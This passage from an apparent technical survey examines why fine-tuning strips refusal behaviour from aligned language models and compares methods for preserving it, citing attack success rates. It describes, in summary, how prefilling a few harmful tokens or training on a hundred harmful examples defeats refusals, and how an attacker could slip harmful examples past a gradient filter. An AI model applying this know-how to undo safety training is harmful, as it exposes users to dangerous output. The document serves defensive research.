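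Guo and colleagues also copied internal states from the aligned model into the damaged one at the position where the answer begins. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusal and compliance. But after that layer the model does little more than convert the state into word scores, so this is nearly the same as copying the aligned model's output. Copying states from earlier layers had less effect, which suggests that later layers matter. However, this test may understate the role of earlier layers, because later ones still read the damaged model's states for the rest of the prompt.

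The damage was also less specific to safety than their account suggests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, the Qwen models with extra safety training lost 3 to 5 points after the 100 examples, but the Llama models lost 14 to 16.

Guo and colleagues locate the failure in the last layers, whereas Zheng and colleagues emphasise the bottom ones. Both could be right if a change near the bottom alters the input to the last layers. Repeating the same harmless update, first with the bottom layers frozen and then with the last layers frozen, would help settle this.

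### The first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a simpler reason why refusals are easy to lose. They compared aligned and pre-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on harmful answers, one token at a time. The KL divergence between the two versions was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins. The aligned Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

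The probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

π(h|x) = π(h₁|x) · π(h₂, h₃, …|x, h₁)

If alignment training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first few tokens from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, even though the model is just as likely to complete the answer once it has begun. Anything that makes those first tokens more likely again also makes the harmful answer more likely. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 completed it harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

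Fine-tuning can have the same effect. On 100 openly harmful examples, the loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the aligned model gave a compliant answer the lowest probability. Six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. The first few tokens seem to matter for harmless data too. Training Llama 2 on dialogue summaries raised the rate to 23.4%, but only to 3.2% when Qi and colleagues strongly restrained changes at the first five tokens. Gemma kept almost all its refusals with or without this restraint.

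*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) connects this finding to spurious forgetting. If alignment affects only the first few tokens of a response, a small update can disrupt it and a small repair can restore it.

Safety training can change more than the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which a refusal often interrupts a harmful answer. The success rate of the five-token attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and the model also lost less safety in later benign fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens nearly three times as much as standard DPO did.

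### Does a small repair show that the value survived?

Guo and colleagues also repaired their damaged models. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example update, and 50 were enough after an update with 5,000. They restored some refusals without training by making each answer start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". On the two Llama models with extra safety training, this lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% and from 59.6% to 2.1%. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge of safety, so the knowledge must have survived.

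However, Qi and colleagues had already tried starting answers with an apology on pre-trained Llama 2, which has no alignment training to recover. Starting with "I apologize" lowered its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 14.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered it to 2.1%. Pre-training alone teaches a model that an apology usually leads to a refusal, so these openings reduce harmful answers whether or not any alignment survives.

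If a model gives a user dangerous instructions, it does not help that the ability to refuse is still present in its weights. A developer deciding whether to release the model should therefore treat a value that no longer governs its behaviour as lost. The distinction matters more when the developer plans a repair, because a value that is still present might be restored with ten examples instead of ten thousand. Even then, the developer mainly needs to know whether a small repair works, and an explanation of the model's internals helps only if it predicts when one will.

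The routing account also gives the objection some support. If pre-training supplies the recognition of harm and alignment training supplies the route to a refusal, then what survives is the recognition, which alignment training didn't teach. Recognition can also be present without a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states distinguish harmful content more and more clearly as an answer gets longer, when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the states there.

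Better evidence would come from training two models on the same ten refusals, the damaged one and a copy that had the same pre-training and harmless fine-tuning but no safety training. If the damaged model relearned to refuse from far fewer examples than the copy needed, some of its alignment must have remained. Guo and colleagues don't report this comparison, and the main safety experiment by Zheng and colleagues doesn't include it.

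Another test would follow the biographies more closely. A developer could first teach a model several arbitrary rules, such as which helpline to recommend for each kind of crisis, and then disrupt them with a harmless update. The developer would then repair the model using examples of only some of the rules. If the model also recovered the others, which it couldn't have guessed, they must have survived in the weights.

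Researchers could also try to restore the behaviour without any examples. Reversing the whole update always restores it, so doing that can't show whether the value was erased. Removing one small part of the update is informative if the model keeps its new skill. Palit and colleagues did this for facts in a pretrained language model. Removing a single direction from each weight update improved recall of the old facts at the same accuracy on the new ones.

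Researchers should also test any repaired model for over-refusal. Guo and colleagues instead report scores on general tests. These scores stayed broadly stable, although two of eight repaired models lost more than ten points on yes-or-no reading questions. The software they used normally scores such tests by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so a model that refused everything in conversation could still do well.

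All these repairs concern refusals, which tend to begin with one of a few stock phrases. Honesty and fairness have no standard opening that a handful of examples could bring back, and no one tried to restore either value in these experiments.

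## Can old values be protected without any of the old training examples?

A developer without the alignment data cannot replay it, but still has a working copy of the old model. The model's weights and answers both contain information about the old behaviour, and an update can use either.

### Holding the important weights in place

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving the weights and makes it steepest for those that mattered most to the old task:

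L(θ) = L₂(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₁ᵢ)²

Here L₂ is the loss on the new data, θ₁ᵢ is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is that weight's importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) derives this formula from probability theory. Training on the old data makes some settings of the weights more plausible than others. A developer who knew exactly how plausible each setting was would no longer need the old data. This distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on the old weights. The curve is narrow for weights that the old task depends on and wide for the others. Taking the negative logarithm of the curve gives the penalty.

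The importance of a weight is its diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix:

Fᵢ = average of ( ∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ )²

For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix would have 49 billion billion entries. Its diagonal has 7 billion, one for each weight. *Continual Learning* (2020) averages over inputs from the old data and answers sampled from the model.

EWC therefore needs no old data during the update, but someone must have had some beforehand to compute the importance weights. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 training images were enough for a stable estimate. A company that releases an aligned model could publish the importance weights with it. If it doesn't, the user has to find substitute prompts, such as a public list of harmful requests, and compute the weights from the model's answers.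 These weights protect only the behavior that the prompts test, so a list of harmful requests with no invitations to flatter won't protect the model's resistance to flattery.

The two-weight example from the account of curvature shows what the penalty can do. With importance weights of 100 for a and 1 for b, and λ = 1, the total loss is

L₂ + (100a² + b²)/2

Setting its two derivatives to zero gives 101a = b/2 and 2b = 1 + a/2, so training ends near a = 0.0025 and b = 0.50. The table compares this with other ways of training on the same task.

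| Training | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0 |
| Plain, to the end | 0 | 23.1 |
| Plain, stopped after 6 steps | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Equal importance (1 and 1), λ = 1 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| EWC (100 and 1), λ = 1 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| EWC (100 and 1), λ = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

EWC prevents nearly all of the damage, but the new loss falls only from 0.67 to 0.29. A weaker penalty lets the model learn more and forget more. No setting lets the model fully learn the new task and also preserve the old one, because the new task's best solution has a at 2/3, which does too much damage to the old task. Knowing which weight matters still helps a good deal. Stopping plain training early, at about the same new loss, does twice as much damage as EWC, and a penalty that treats both weights alike does eight times as much.

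The example makes EWC look better than it is because the old loss has exactly the shape the method assumes. Real losses differ from that shape in at least two ways that matter for alignment.

Importance weights can understate how much an update would damage a firm refusal. Fisher information is low when a model refuses confidently, as Guo and colleagues measured. If a single score makes a model refuse 99% of the time, the score's importance is only about 0.01. That figure is correct near the old weights, where a small change to the score does little harm. But if the update moves the score far enough to cut refusals to 50%, the penalty is 0.10 before multiplying by λ, while the actual KL divergence from the old model is 0.64.

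Keeping only the diagonal also ignores interactions between weights. Suppose a thousand equally important weights affect refusals only through their sum. Moving them all in the same direction by the same amount does a thousand times the damage that EWC estimates, while moving half up and half down by that amount does none. Springer and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the curvature around safe answers. These directions probably combine many weights, and a diagonal approximation is least accurate in that case.

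### Holding the answers in place

The other approach lets the weights move but penalises changes in what the model outputs. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) (LwF) developed it for image classifiers. Before the update, the developer runs every new image through the old network and records its outputs for the old tasks. The network then learns the new labels while a second loss term pushes it to reproduce the recorded outputs:

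L = L₂ + λ · D(old outputs, new outputs)

D is a distillation loss, which measures how far the new outputs are from the recorded ones, usually after softening both. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) uses a softening temperature of 2 and weights the two loss terms equally. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 become 0.875 and 0.125, so the less likely outputs count for more. Other methods match the network's internal states instead of its outputs.

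For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a KL penalty on the new prompts,

λ · KL( π₁(·|x) ‖ π_θ(·|x) )

where π₁ is the old model and π_θ the one in training. The penalty in the usual reinforcement-learning objective has the two models in the opposite order, so it averages over the answers of the model in training.

LwF depends on the new inputs being a good substitute for the old ones. According to *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022), the new inputs may represent the old tasks poorly, and the method should help when old and new images look alike. A mathematics update, for example, contains no requests that an aligned model should refuse, so the model's answers to mathematics problems can stay close to the old ones while its answers to harmful requests change.

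There is a further difficulty that image classifiers avoid. LwF gives the network a separate set of outputs for each new task, so it can learn new labels without disturbing the old outputs. A language model has one set of token probabilities, and on the new prompts the developer wants them to change. Suppose the old model gives the right answer a probability of p₁. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the lowest total loss comes when the new model gives it a probability of

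p = (1 + λp₁) / (1 + λ)

If p₁ is 0.2 and λ is 1, then p is 0.6. The penalty prevents half of the intended improvement and may not protect any refusals.

A penalty can still work if it acts on something that harmless and harmful prompts share. When Qi and colleagues restrained changes to the first five tokens of each answer, training on dialogue summaries did much less damage to Llama 2's refusals. Nearly every answer begins with one of a few standard openings, so the constraint applied to summaries probably carried over to harmful prompts. A developer can also apply the penalty to extra prompts, such as publicly available harmful requests, with the old model's answers as the target. This covers only the behaviours the developer remembers to include, and it is close to replaying old training examples.

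Bach and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on three aligned models. They trained each model on four harmless datasets in turn: Dolly, school mathematics, medical examination questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, averaged over the four stages and three random seeds.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Qwen3 (4 billion) |
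|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference, although it lengthened training by 42%. EWC halved the rate on Qwen 2.5 but did little for the other two models. The AdvBench figures contradict the paper's claim that EWC made Llama less safe. EWC did worse than plain fine-tuning on Llama only on HarmBench, a test with more varied attacks, where the rate was 31.0% against 27.8%.

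### Training on the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from another source, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much the two methods make a model forget. They trained the 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. The supervised runs on mathematics and chemistry used correct answers from larger models. The reinforcement-learning runs used the same prompts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty.

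Because any method forgets less if it learns less, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-task scores at each level of new-task accuracy. With reinforcement learning, the old scores hardly moved as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning couldn't reach similar accuracy without losing old abilities, most of all in mathematics. A robot-control model with 7 billion weights showed the same contrast. Using a larger model didn't help, since Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights showed much the same trade-off between learning and forgetting under supervised fine-tuning on chemistry.

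To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small network that they could train hundreds of times. It learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so there were many equally accurate solutions. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

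The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new networks on the new task, KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the network before the update. In the small network, a curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. Distance between the weights explained 58% when scaled by Fisher information, as in EWC, and 34% when unscaled. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. It is useful when the old data is unavailable, because measuring it takes only the new prompts and a copy of the old model.

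The six tests of old abilities covered common sense, general knowledge, programming, following instructions, and truthfulness. The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and it comes closest to testing a value. None of the six measured refusals, over-refusal or harmlessness, so the experiments don't establish that reinforcement learning preserves alignment.

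The six Dolly runs by Bach and colleagues are weak evidence that KL divergence also tracks refusals. In both models, the runs that ended further from the aligned model also had higher attack success rates. But the scale differs between models. A Qwen run with a divergence of 0.17 had an attack success rate of 5.8%, while a Llama run with a divergence of 0.14 had a rate of 15.1%. A developer might therefore use KL divergence to rank updates of one model, but not to set a single safety limit for all models.

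Training a model on its own answers keeps it close to the original model. For example, suppose a model answers a problem wrongly with probability 0.6, correctly in its own wording with probability 0.399, and correctly in a textbook's wording with probability 0.001. If the model is trained to drop the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their old proportions, it will always be right, and its KL divergence from the original will be ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. If it is trained to give only the textbook's wording, it will also always be right, but the divergence will be ln(1/0.001), or 6.9.

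Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all models that always answer correctly, the closest to the old model is the one that gives only the old model's correct answers, in the same relative proportions. They extend the proof to reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, under conditions that neural networks do not strictly meet. The proof measures closeness by KL(π‖π₀), where π is the new model and π₀ is the old one, but KL(π₀‖π) was the best predictor of forgetting. This mismatch is probably harmless here, since KL(π‖π₀) still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

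Two further experiments show that where the training answers come from matters more than the algorithm. On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot as little as full reinforcement learning, which also makes wrong answers less likely. SimPO also makes wrong answers less likely but learns from fixed examples, and it behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In the small network, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit by sampling many answers from the old model and using ordinary fine-tuning on the good ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes such results as implicit regularisation, because the model stays close to the old one without a penalty for moving away.

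The explicit KL penalty may have done so little for Bach and colleagues because it was too weak. Their models also still learned from fixed answers that other people had written, so the loss term for fitting those answers worked against the penalty.

This approach requires a model that already gives good answers sometimes, so that there is something to reinforce, and a way to recognise those answers. A developer teaching a new norm may not have either. A program can check a sum, but people or another model must judge honesty, and training will reinforce any mistakes they make.

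### A model as its own teacher

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) remove the need for a judge in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the prompt and an expert's demonstration, while the student sees only the prompt. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's for the same text. After the update, the model should behave without the demonstration as it previously did with it. They report higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than with supervised fine-tuning. They also report that one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. These results concern skills and knowledge, and showing that refusals also survive would require a separate test.

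*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes this method, which shows the teacher demonstrations, from two related ones. One shows the teacher the correct solution to a mathematics problem, and the other shows it feedback such as error messages. Norms rarely come with a correct solution or an error message, so demonstrations suit them best.

Self-distillation can teach only what a demonstration in the prompt can already bring out. This may not be much of a limit for values, since Arora and colleagues found that telling an aligned model to express a value changed its texts far more than training the model did. But prompts can also have side effects, such as the loss of helpfulness that Chen and Shen saw. A student that imitates a prompted model with such a side effect would learn it along with the value, and would keep it without the prompt. Nobody has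 yet measured how often this happens.

### Leaving out the examples with the largest gradients

A developer who must train on other people's answers can still choose which ones to use. For their Dolly runs, Bach and colleagues picked 3,000 of 15,000 examples, taking either those with the largest gradients in the aligned model, those closest to the median, or a random selection. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench.

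| Examples | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients did the most damage, even though their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, about a fifth of the 54.6 tokens for examples with mid-sized gradients. This fits the results on reinforcement learning, since in both cases the harm comes from training towards answers that the old model was unlikely to give. Here, those answers were unusually short.

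For longer training, Bach and colleagues make the selection afresh in every batch:

1. Compute the loss of each example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average. About 68% remain.
2. Compute the length of each remaining example's gradient, and find the median.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median, up to a fifth of the original batch.

The model learns from six examples in a batch of 32. The loss filter comes first because computing a separate gradient for every example is slow. Even so, training takes 1.5 times as long as usual.

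In the sequence of four datasets, this selection reduced the average attack success rate to 10.2% on Qwen 2.5, 18.3% on Llama 3.1 and 6.0% on Qwen3. Training on a random fifth of the data gave 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, which is the fair comparison because less training does less damage anyway. Limiting the size of the gradients without removing any examples left the rate on Qwen 2.5 at 31.2%, so the content of the removed examples seems to matter, not just the size of the steps they cause. O-LoRA, which confines each new task to weight changes at right angles to earlier ones, came close to the selection method on Qwen3, with 6.8%.

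The order of the datasets also made a large difference. When Llama 3.1 learned the medical questions before the mathematics, training on a random fifth of the data gave a rate of 7.8% instead of 31.9%, and the selection method gave 1.0%. A developer might therefore gain as much from reordering the updates as from choosing the examples.

Models learn somewhat less of the new tasks when their training examples are selected this way. Right after the mathematics stage, Qwen3 solved 69.9% of the test problems with the method and 76.6% without it. All three models also learned the medical questions slightly less well. But Qwen3 retained more of the mathematics with selection, solving 61.8% of the problems at the end of the sequence, compared with 40.4% after plain fine-tuning. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients preserved refusals even better, but lowered average task scores by another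 0.8 to 1.9 points.

The method relies on the assumption that examples with large gradients are dispensable. That is reasonable for Dolly, where thousands of other examples teach much the same thing, but it is a poor assumption for a correction or a new norm. If a model has to stop doing something it now does confidently, every useful example will conflict with its present answers and produce a large gradient. The median gradient would then be large too, so selecting examples near it would do little to protect the old values. In a mixed dataset, the filter might discard the examples that express the new norm. It would also be hard for a developer with 50 examples to train on only ten of them. Finally, a moderate gradient doesn't prove that an example is harmless, and an attacker could write harmful examples that pass the filter.

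### Gentler settings

Part of the damage may come from careless training. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches that contribute to each step. With smaller or steadier steps, and more passes through the data to make up for slower learning, the attack success rate of a Llama 2 model trained on Dolly fell from 16.0% to 4.6%. They also tried keeping a running average of the weights during training:

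average ← η · average + (1 − η) · current weights

The table shows the results on direct harmful requests from AdvBench and disguised ones from WildJailbreak, such as requests written as part of a story.

| Model | Requests | Usual settings | Tuned settings | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Direct | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 | Disguised | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
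| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | Direct | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Disguised | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3 (3 billion) | Direct | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 | Disguised | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data need not severely damage safety. Their results support this for direct harmful requests to Llama 2. The tuned Qwen and Phi models still answered 13% and 18% of direct harmful requests, and disguised ones succeeded about half the time or more on all three models. The comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the weakness to disguised requests they already had.

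Penalizing every weight equally for moving away from its old value hardly helped. It lowered Llama 2's rate on Dolly to 14.4% and left the rate on Alpaca unchanged at 18.5%, while scores for general usefulness fell in both cases. This may be because, as in the two-weight example, a penalty that ignores importance mostly acts on weights that don't matter.

Averaging the weights gave the best results, but the printed formula doesn't explain them. At the recommended η of 0.25, each step multiplies the original weights' share of the average by a quarter, so after ten steps that share is below one millionth. The average would then be almost identical to the current weights and couldn't preserve what the original model knew. Either the researchers' program differs from the formula or the benefit has another cause, so it makes sense to test the method before using it.

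Tuning works only if the model can learn the update in small steps. It also requires harmful test prompts so that the developer can tell which settings are safe. The usefulness scores come from MT-Bench, a general test of following instructions, so they don't prove that the gently trained models learned as much from Dolly. The tuned Llama 2 model also showed a sign of over-refusal, scoring 74.8% on harmless requests that resemble attacks, compared with 80.5% under the usual settings. Averaging the weights avoided most of that drop.

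### Does the training objective matter?

Every developer can also choose the loss function. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train five aligned models of 2 to 9 billion weights on the same tasks with six different objectives. They varied the training from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, or roughly 125 to 4,000 mathematics problems if each problem and its solution take about 200 tokens.

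Two of the objectives were supervised fine-tuning with and without a KL penalty. Two others, DPO and ORPO, train the model on pairs of answers. ORPO combines the ordinary supervised loss with a term that favours the better answer. A fifth tags training examples as showing safe or unsafe behaviour. In the last, inoculation prompting, half of the training prompts include an instruction to misbehave, so that any bad behaviour the model picks up may become tied to that instruction.

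With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training data, the choice of training objective made little difference to the attack success rate, so a developer with a few hundred examples has little to gain from choosing one objective over another. Beyond 200,000 tokens, the attack success rates diverged. On Llama 3.1, attacks that told the model to play an unrestricted character succeeded increasingly often as the amount of training data grew under supervised fine-tuning or DPO, and least often after ORPO. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0%, compared with an attack success rate of 9.3% and an accuracy of 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

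The results are less clear when averaged over all attacks and amounts of training. On mathematics, the KL penalty had the highest attack success rate of the six objectives, 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for plain supervised fine-tuning and 6.8% for ORPO. Inoculation prompting had a rate of 10.1%, although Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend it as a practical default. On the other three tasks, the rates for all six objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two percentage points.

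ORPO's advantage is also not available to everyone, because the researchers used unsafe answers as the rejected responses in its training pairs. DPO training used unsafe answers in the same way, with no clear benefit. A developer without safety data would have to write or generate such answers first. Inoculation prompting needs no safety data, but the developer must guess which misbehaviour to name in the prompt.

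The KL penalty did better on a measure unrelated to refusals. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked the models questions designed to detect narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. After 400,000 tokens or more of harmless mathematics, models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting gave more answers that matched these traits. Models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant change at any amount of training. Even a very light KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, kept these answers steady, but it didn't make the model any harder to attack, so a developer would have to test both to know what the penalty protects.

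## How far do a few stored examples protect old values, and when do they fail?

A developer who has kept even a small part of the alignment data, D₁, can use it during the update. The simplest way is plain replay, which mixes the stored examples into the new data:

L = L₂ + β · (average loss on the stored examples)

β sets how much weight the stored examples get. A stored example is usually a prompt paired with a good answer, such as a harmful request with a refusal. Replay trains the model on prompts where the old behaviour matters, while LwF uses only the new prompts.

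### Storing scores as well as answers

Before a language model gives probabilities for the next token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues proposed storing these scores along with the examples. Their method, dark experience replay (DER), penalises any difference between the current scores f_θ(x) and the stored ones z:

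L_DER = L₂ + λ · average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

A written refusal shows only which token came next, while the scores also record how the old model ranked all the other tokens. If the old model refused a borderline request with probability 0.7 and the store holds one of those refusals, plain replay pushes the probability towards 1, which can make the model refuse more than it used to. DER's penalty is zero when the scores are unchanged and grows if they move in either direction, so it pulls the model back to its old behaviour, including its faults. DER++ combines the plain replay loss with DER's penalty.

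The scores take up a lot of space. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 250 answers of 100 tokens each have 800 million scores. A developer who still has the old model can recompute them during training instead of storing them.

### Removing the part of an update that does harm

Stored examples can also show which updates to avoid. This is the idea behind A-GEM, which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*. At each step the method computes the gradient g of the new loss and the gradient g_old of the loss on a random batch of stored examples. If g · g_old is zero or positive, the update goes ahead. If it is negative, A-GEM removes the part of g that would raise the old loss:

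g̃ = g − [ (g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old) ] g_old

With two weights, let g = (3, −4) and g_old = (1, 2). Then g · g_old = 3 − 8 = −5 and g_old · g_old = 5, so

g̃ = (3, −4) + (1, 2) = (4, −2)

At a step size of 0.01, the original update would lower the new loss by about 0.25 and raise the old loss by about 0.05. The corrected update would lower the new loss by about 0.20, four-fifths as much, and leave the old loss unchanged. If g had been (−1, −2), exactly opposite to g_old, then g̃ would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that batch.

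This projection guarantees that the loss won't rise only for the stored examples in the current batch, and only under very small steps of plain gradient descent. Alssum and colleagues therefore overstate the guarantee when they write that the projection formally ensures that the loss on the stored examples doesn't rise. In the two-weight example from the account of curvature, the old gradient is zero at the start, so A-GEM leaves the first step unchanged and the old loss rises to 0.005. A-GEM then resists further increases but has no term that reverses the first one. Replay has such a term, and it pulls harder as the stored answers become less probable.

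### Unlearning first, or merging afterwards

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning*, worry about the opposite problem, that a model which holds on to everything old has too little room for anything new. Their Refresh Learning adds a detour to an existing method such as replay. Before an update, it moves the weights a little way up the current loss, which they call unlearning:

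θ′ = θ + γ F⁻¹ ∇L(θ) + noise

It then computes the gradient at θ′ and uses it for the ordinary step from θ. F holds the same importance values as in EWC. If two weights have equal gradients, one with an importance of 100 moves only a hundredth as far as one with an importance of 1, so the move to θ′ mostly spares the weights the old task depends on. Wang and colleagues show that this roughly amounts to a penalty on large gradients, which favours flat regions of the loss. They call the added training time marginal, although they measured it at 81%.

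*MagMax* (Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2024) keeps old weights instead of old examples. It trains the model on the new data as usual, then merges the weights from before and after the update. For each weight, it compares the total change from the pre-trained value after each round of training, keeps the larger change, ignoring its sign, and multiplies it by a scaling factor. Suppose three weights differ from their pre-trained values by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 after alignment, and by 0.1, −0.6 and 0.1 after the update. The merged changes are 0.5, −0.6 and 0.1 before scaling, so the first weight returns to its aligned value. But if the first weight's change after the update were −0.7, the merged model would keep −0.7, which reverses the change made by alignment.

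These methods all come from work on image classifiers, where their results differ widely. Wang and colleagues trained a network on ten kinds of picture, two kinds at a time, with room to store 500 pictures. Its final accuracy over all ten kinds was 19.6% with plain fine-tuning, 22.7% with A-GEM, 57.7% with plain replay and 72.7% with DER++. Training on all ten kinds at once gave 92.2%.

### Six methods on one aligned model

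Alssum and colleagues adapted these methods to language models. They aligned pre-trained models with LoRA on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then trained the aligned Llama 2 model for three passes on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 film reviews or 10,000 programming tasks. The store held 250 examples from the alignment set, or 500 when the new task was programming. They averaged the attack success rate over three public sets of harmful requests, with another language model as the judge.

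| Training on clean data | Mathematics: attacks succeed | Mathematics: solved | Film reviews: attacks succeed | Film reviews: correct | Code: attacks succeed | Code: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
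| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The three methods that store examples kept the attack success rate below 2% on every task. Of the other methods, LwF came closest to this result, while EWC and MagMax left the model far less safe after mathematics training.

The stored examples did little harm to new skills, except that Refresh Learning lowered accuracy on film reviews by eight points. The model solved 110 of the 500 mathematics test problems with DER and 124 with plain fine-tuning, a gap that chance could produce. EWC's result on code is harder to attribute to chance, since the model solved 14 of 164 problems instead of 34. With EWC, the model also lost much of its old safety on mathematics.

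This comparison doesn't include plain replay, so it doesn't show how much DER's scores or the unlearning step contribute on clean data. Replaying the refusals alone might have done nearly as well.

A-GEM's success could help explain why harmless data cause damage, but Alssum and colleagues don't report the angles between old and new gradients, so the result could support either of two explanations. The lowest average cosine that Bhandari and colleagues measured between old and new gradients was −0.007, at which A-GEM would remove a component only 0.7% as long as the new gradient. If the gradients in the mathematics run were similar, removing this small component at each step was enough to cut the attack success rate from 66.0% to 0.9%, which would support the theory that a few directions matter far more to alignment than the rest. If the gradients opposed each other strongly, the result would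 support gradient conflict instead.

DER also did well on two other models that were aligned and then trained on mathematics. With DER, attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion weights and 4.0% of the time on a Gemma model with 2 billion, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% after plain fine-tuning. LwF lowered the Mistral model's mathematics score by 13 points, while DER lowered it by less than two.

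### How many stored examples are enough?

Alssum and colleagues tested different store sizes on the contaminated mathematics data, a tenth of which was harmful. Plain fine-tuning on this data had left an attack success rate of 76.7%. Under DER, the rate was 3.5% with 50 stored examples, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250, and the model solved 21.8%, 20.4% and 20.8% of the mathematics problems, respectively. Storing five times as many examples lowered the attack success rate by about one percentage point, and some of that difference may be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs.

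A small store can do much to protect old values because training can reuse each example many times. With batches of five, three passes through 5,000 examples take 3,000 steps. If every step replayed one stored example, each example would come up 12 times in a store of 250 and 60 times in a store of 50. The smaller store would have less variety in its requests, but the pull towards refusing would stay about as strong. Alssum and colleagues did not test stores smaller than 50.

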